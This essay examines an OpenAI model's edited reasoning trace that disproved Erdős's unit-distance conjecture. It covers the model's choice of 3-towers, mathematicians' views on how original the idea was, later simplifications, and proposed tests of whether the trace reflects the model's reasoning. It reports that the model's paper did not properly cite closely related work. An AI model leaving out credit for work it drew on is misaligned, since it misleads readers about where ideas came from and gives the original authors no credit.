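Pages 8 and 9 are more likely to contain the insight, though they read more like bookkeeping. The model extends Erdős's method to larger fields but only recovers his bound ("Degree has not helped yet"). It then tries letting one small prime split into many pairs. A rough calculation gives about n² unit distances, which the known upper bound of n^(4/3) rules out, so the model concludes that it has overlooked a loss and tries to find it. It ends up looking for a tower of fields in which a fixed prime splits completely and the loss per degree stays bounded.

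That is close to a list of the main ingredients of the proof. But the model adds, "I do not know a ready-made theorem here", and leaves this promising idea for other approaches, like the models that abandoned good answers to picture puzzles. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, finds the crucial idea in a different paragraph, which begins "Suppose optimistically that". He says the model had been running through ideas quickly, but worked methodically towards the proof from that point.

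One of the approaches the model set aside may also have been better than the model judged. For many pages it considered a different source of steps of length 1, from fields in which some values are real and others complex. It gave up because it could not show that enough of these steps were small. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* uses closely related steps to refute the sharper form of the conjecture, which is the form in OpenAI's prompt. Its gain is smaller than the model's, because the extra term in the exponent still shrinks to zero, though more slowly than in Erdős's bound.

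### Why the model preferred 3-towers

By page 117 the trace contains a nearly complete proof that uses a 2-tower, where the degree of each field over the starting field is a power of 2. The model then lists some drawbacks, including possible "nuisances", and tries a 3-tower instead. Alon and colleagues remark that the reason for this choice is unclear, and that 2-towers are a little simpler to write about.

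The trace gives a better reason than their remark suggests. At this stage the proof needs fields whose numbers take only real values. Complex conjugation, which swaps a number with its mirror image, has order 2 because doing it twice changes nothing. The symmetry group of a layer in a 3-tower has an order that is a power of 3, so it cannot contain an element of order 2. Therefore, if the first field is real, every later field is real too. In a 2-tower this is not automatic, so the proof has to require it.

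The argument is correct. The mathematicians may find 2-towers simpler because they can impose the requirement and cite a standard theorem that covers it. The model's route needs less special treatment of real and complex values, while theirs needs less notation.

Here, unlike on page 6, we can check the summary against the word-for-word answer. The same reason appears in the answer in technical language: using 3 "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues". So an editor did not invent it. It still might not be what determined the choice inside the model, since Claude correctly explained how to add 36 and 59 but had not added them that way.

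The change also required the model to adjust the rest of the argument. In the 2-tower, each chosen prime splits into two in the starting field and adds two conditions to the tower. In the 3-tower it adds three. The proof needs an infinite tower, and too many conditions would make it finite. If the tower needs d generators, it stays infinite as long as the total number of conditions is below d²/4. The model chose about d²/100 primes, which add about 0.03d² conditions. The number of other conditions grows only in proportion to d, so for large d the total is well below d²/4. The passage has almost none of the surface signs of insight, but it shows the model changing one part of an argument and correctly working out what else has to change.

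### What was new in the idea

Of the nine, Shankar argues most strongly for originality. He writes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. In his account, the proof reverses Erdős's method in two ways. It fixes the primes and varies the field, and it lets the degree of the field grow. The first change is familiar in parts of number theory, but the second is much less common. He also notes that the model spends most of the trace looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. He credits the model with some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

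Alon calls the construction elegant and clever, and points out that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, found it clever and natural. It was the first result by an autonomous AI that excited him for its own sake.

Thomas Bloom was very surprised by the news, but less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less when he saw that it generalised Erdős's grid. To find the counterexample, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know the relevant theory of towers. Few people were likely to do all four. Bloom attributes the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of technical machinery.

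Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it intimidating because there are many ways to set up such a construction and most fail. He suggests that AI systems can explore these possibilities for longer without getting overwhelmed. He also warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

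Will Sawin explains why the step was hard to see. The natural generalisation is to fix one larger field and use more and more of its primes. This leads to Erdős's bound again whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model met this obstacle on page 8. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* confirms that fields of bounded degree give only the old bound.

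Gowers tries to estimate how much help an expert would have needed to find the disproof. His first hint is to look for a counterexample, which takes one bit to write down but is worth more than one bit to people who are sure the conjecture is true. The second is to generalise the standard construction. Sawin supplied a third, which is to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to Erdős's related problem about distinct distances. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead, because he could more easily imagine a machine doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. He still would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without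 hesitation.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one for as long as they spent on the model's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Victor Wang points to earlier uses of fields of increasing degree, in combinatorics and elsewhere, and asks whether the mathematicians whose work the model probably used would have wanted this. Wood adds that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also describes the result as suited to a machine.

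These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a search that consists of patience and known tools can still arrive at an idea that is true, not obvious and explanatory. Sawin's point is the best evidence that this idea was not obvious, because it identifies a calculation that would have discouraged people. Wood's claim is hard to test because the experts already knew the answer. The proof qualifies as insight if insight is defined as content. Whether the model had an insight as an event is a separate question, and the mathematicians had only the edited trace as evidence.

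### What people changed

The mathematicians also found that the model had done more work than it needed to. It used many primes, each of which doubled the number of choices for each pair, and it needed enough of them to outweigh the loss from the tower. If ℓ measures the size of the starting construction, the logarithm of the loss grows like ℓ log ℓ, while the number of usable primes grows like ℓ², so the gain exceeds the loss once ℓ is large enough.

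Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if each factor can appear to any power up to k, because each pair then offers k + 1 choices instead of 2, and k can be as large as necessary. Alon and colleagues use the single prime 101 with k at about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, which is why their exponent is so close to 1. They also cite a published theorem by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna that provides towers with infinitely many suitable primes. That theorem makes the model's trade-off unnecessary, and they call its argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

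Others looked for easier versions. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explains that fields generated by many square roots are enough to prove an intermediate result without the theory of infinite towers.

### Four readings of the same proof

For people who care only about checked results, the question is settled. Several number theorists examined the proof, and Alon and colleagues wrote their own version in a few pages. Wang thinks the shortness helped, because people might have been less willing to check a longer proof. This is almost the reverse of the situation with the Riemann hypothesis proof, which Lean has verified but nobody yet fully understands. Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* states this theorem formally as a test problem for AI systems, but confidence in the theorem already rests on people who have read and understood the argument.

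Sceptics can point out that all the main tools were in the literature. The model overlooked a convenient published theorem, which counts against the idea that it simply looked things up but is consistent with Kambhampati's "approximate" retrieval. Pages 8 and 9 are harder to explain as retrieval. If the summary is accurate there, the model detected that its own estimate contradicted a theorem and used the contradiction to find what was missing.

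On the ability view, a proof counts as one success, however difficult it is. The adaptation from 2-towers to 3-towers is stronger evidence, because it shows the model using the idea under changed conditions. A fair test would add variations chosen by someone else. Researchers who look for understanding inside the model cannot yet apply their methods here, because only OpenAI has access to it.

OpenAI probably has, or could produce, most of the records that would help resolve these disagreements. The raw trace would show whether the model wrote the passages on pages 6, 8 and 9, whether they came in that order, and how the model returned to the tower after dropping it. If an editor wrote the passage about enormous degree to connect two topics, it would not be evidence about the model.

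Wood complains that the published result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The failed runs on this problem would help show that, and would also show which passages are associated with success. If the model nearly always turned to number fields, even when it failed, that step would not help identify the runs likely to succeed. If it looked for a tower with a fixed splitting prime only in successful runs, that step would be a much better sign of insight.

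Resampling would test whether a passage influenced what the model wrote after it. OpenAI could apply the removal-and-paraphrase test to the guess on page 6 and to the request for a tower on page 9, provided both are in the raw trace. A large effect for the request and none for the guess would mean that the sentence readers admired had made no difference to the rest of the trace.

Asking the model about related problems would test whether it can use what it found. Sawin has found serious obstacles to two of them, the distinct distances problem and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. For distinct distances, a useful prime of size p improves the count by a factor of only 1 + 1/p, which is too little to make up for the larger field. OpenAI could ask the unchanged May 2026 model, which could not have read Sawin's analysis, whether its method extends to distinct distances. A model that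 understood the argument should find the obstacle, while one that had learned only how the argument goes might say yes.

As a positive test, the same model could also attempt Erdős's sum-product conjecture twice, once with its own unit distance proof in front of it and once without. The conjecture says roughly that any finite set of numbers has either many different sums or many different products. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle it. Bloom had already thought about the problem a good deal, and said that people try harder once they know something might be possible.
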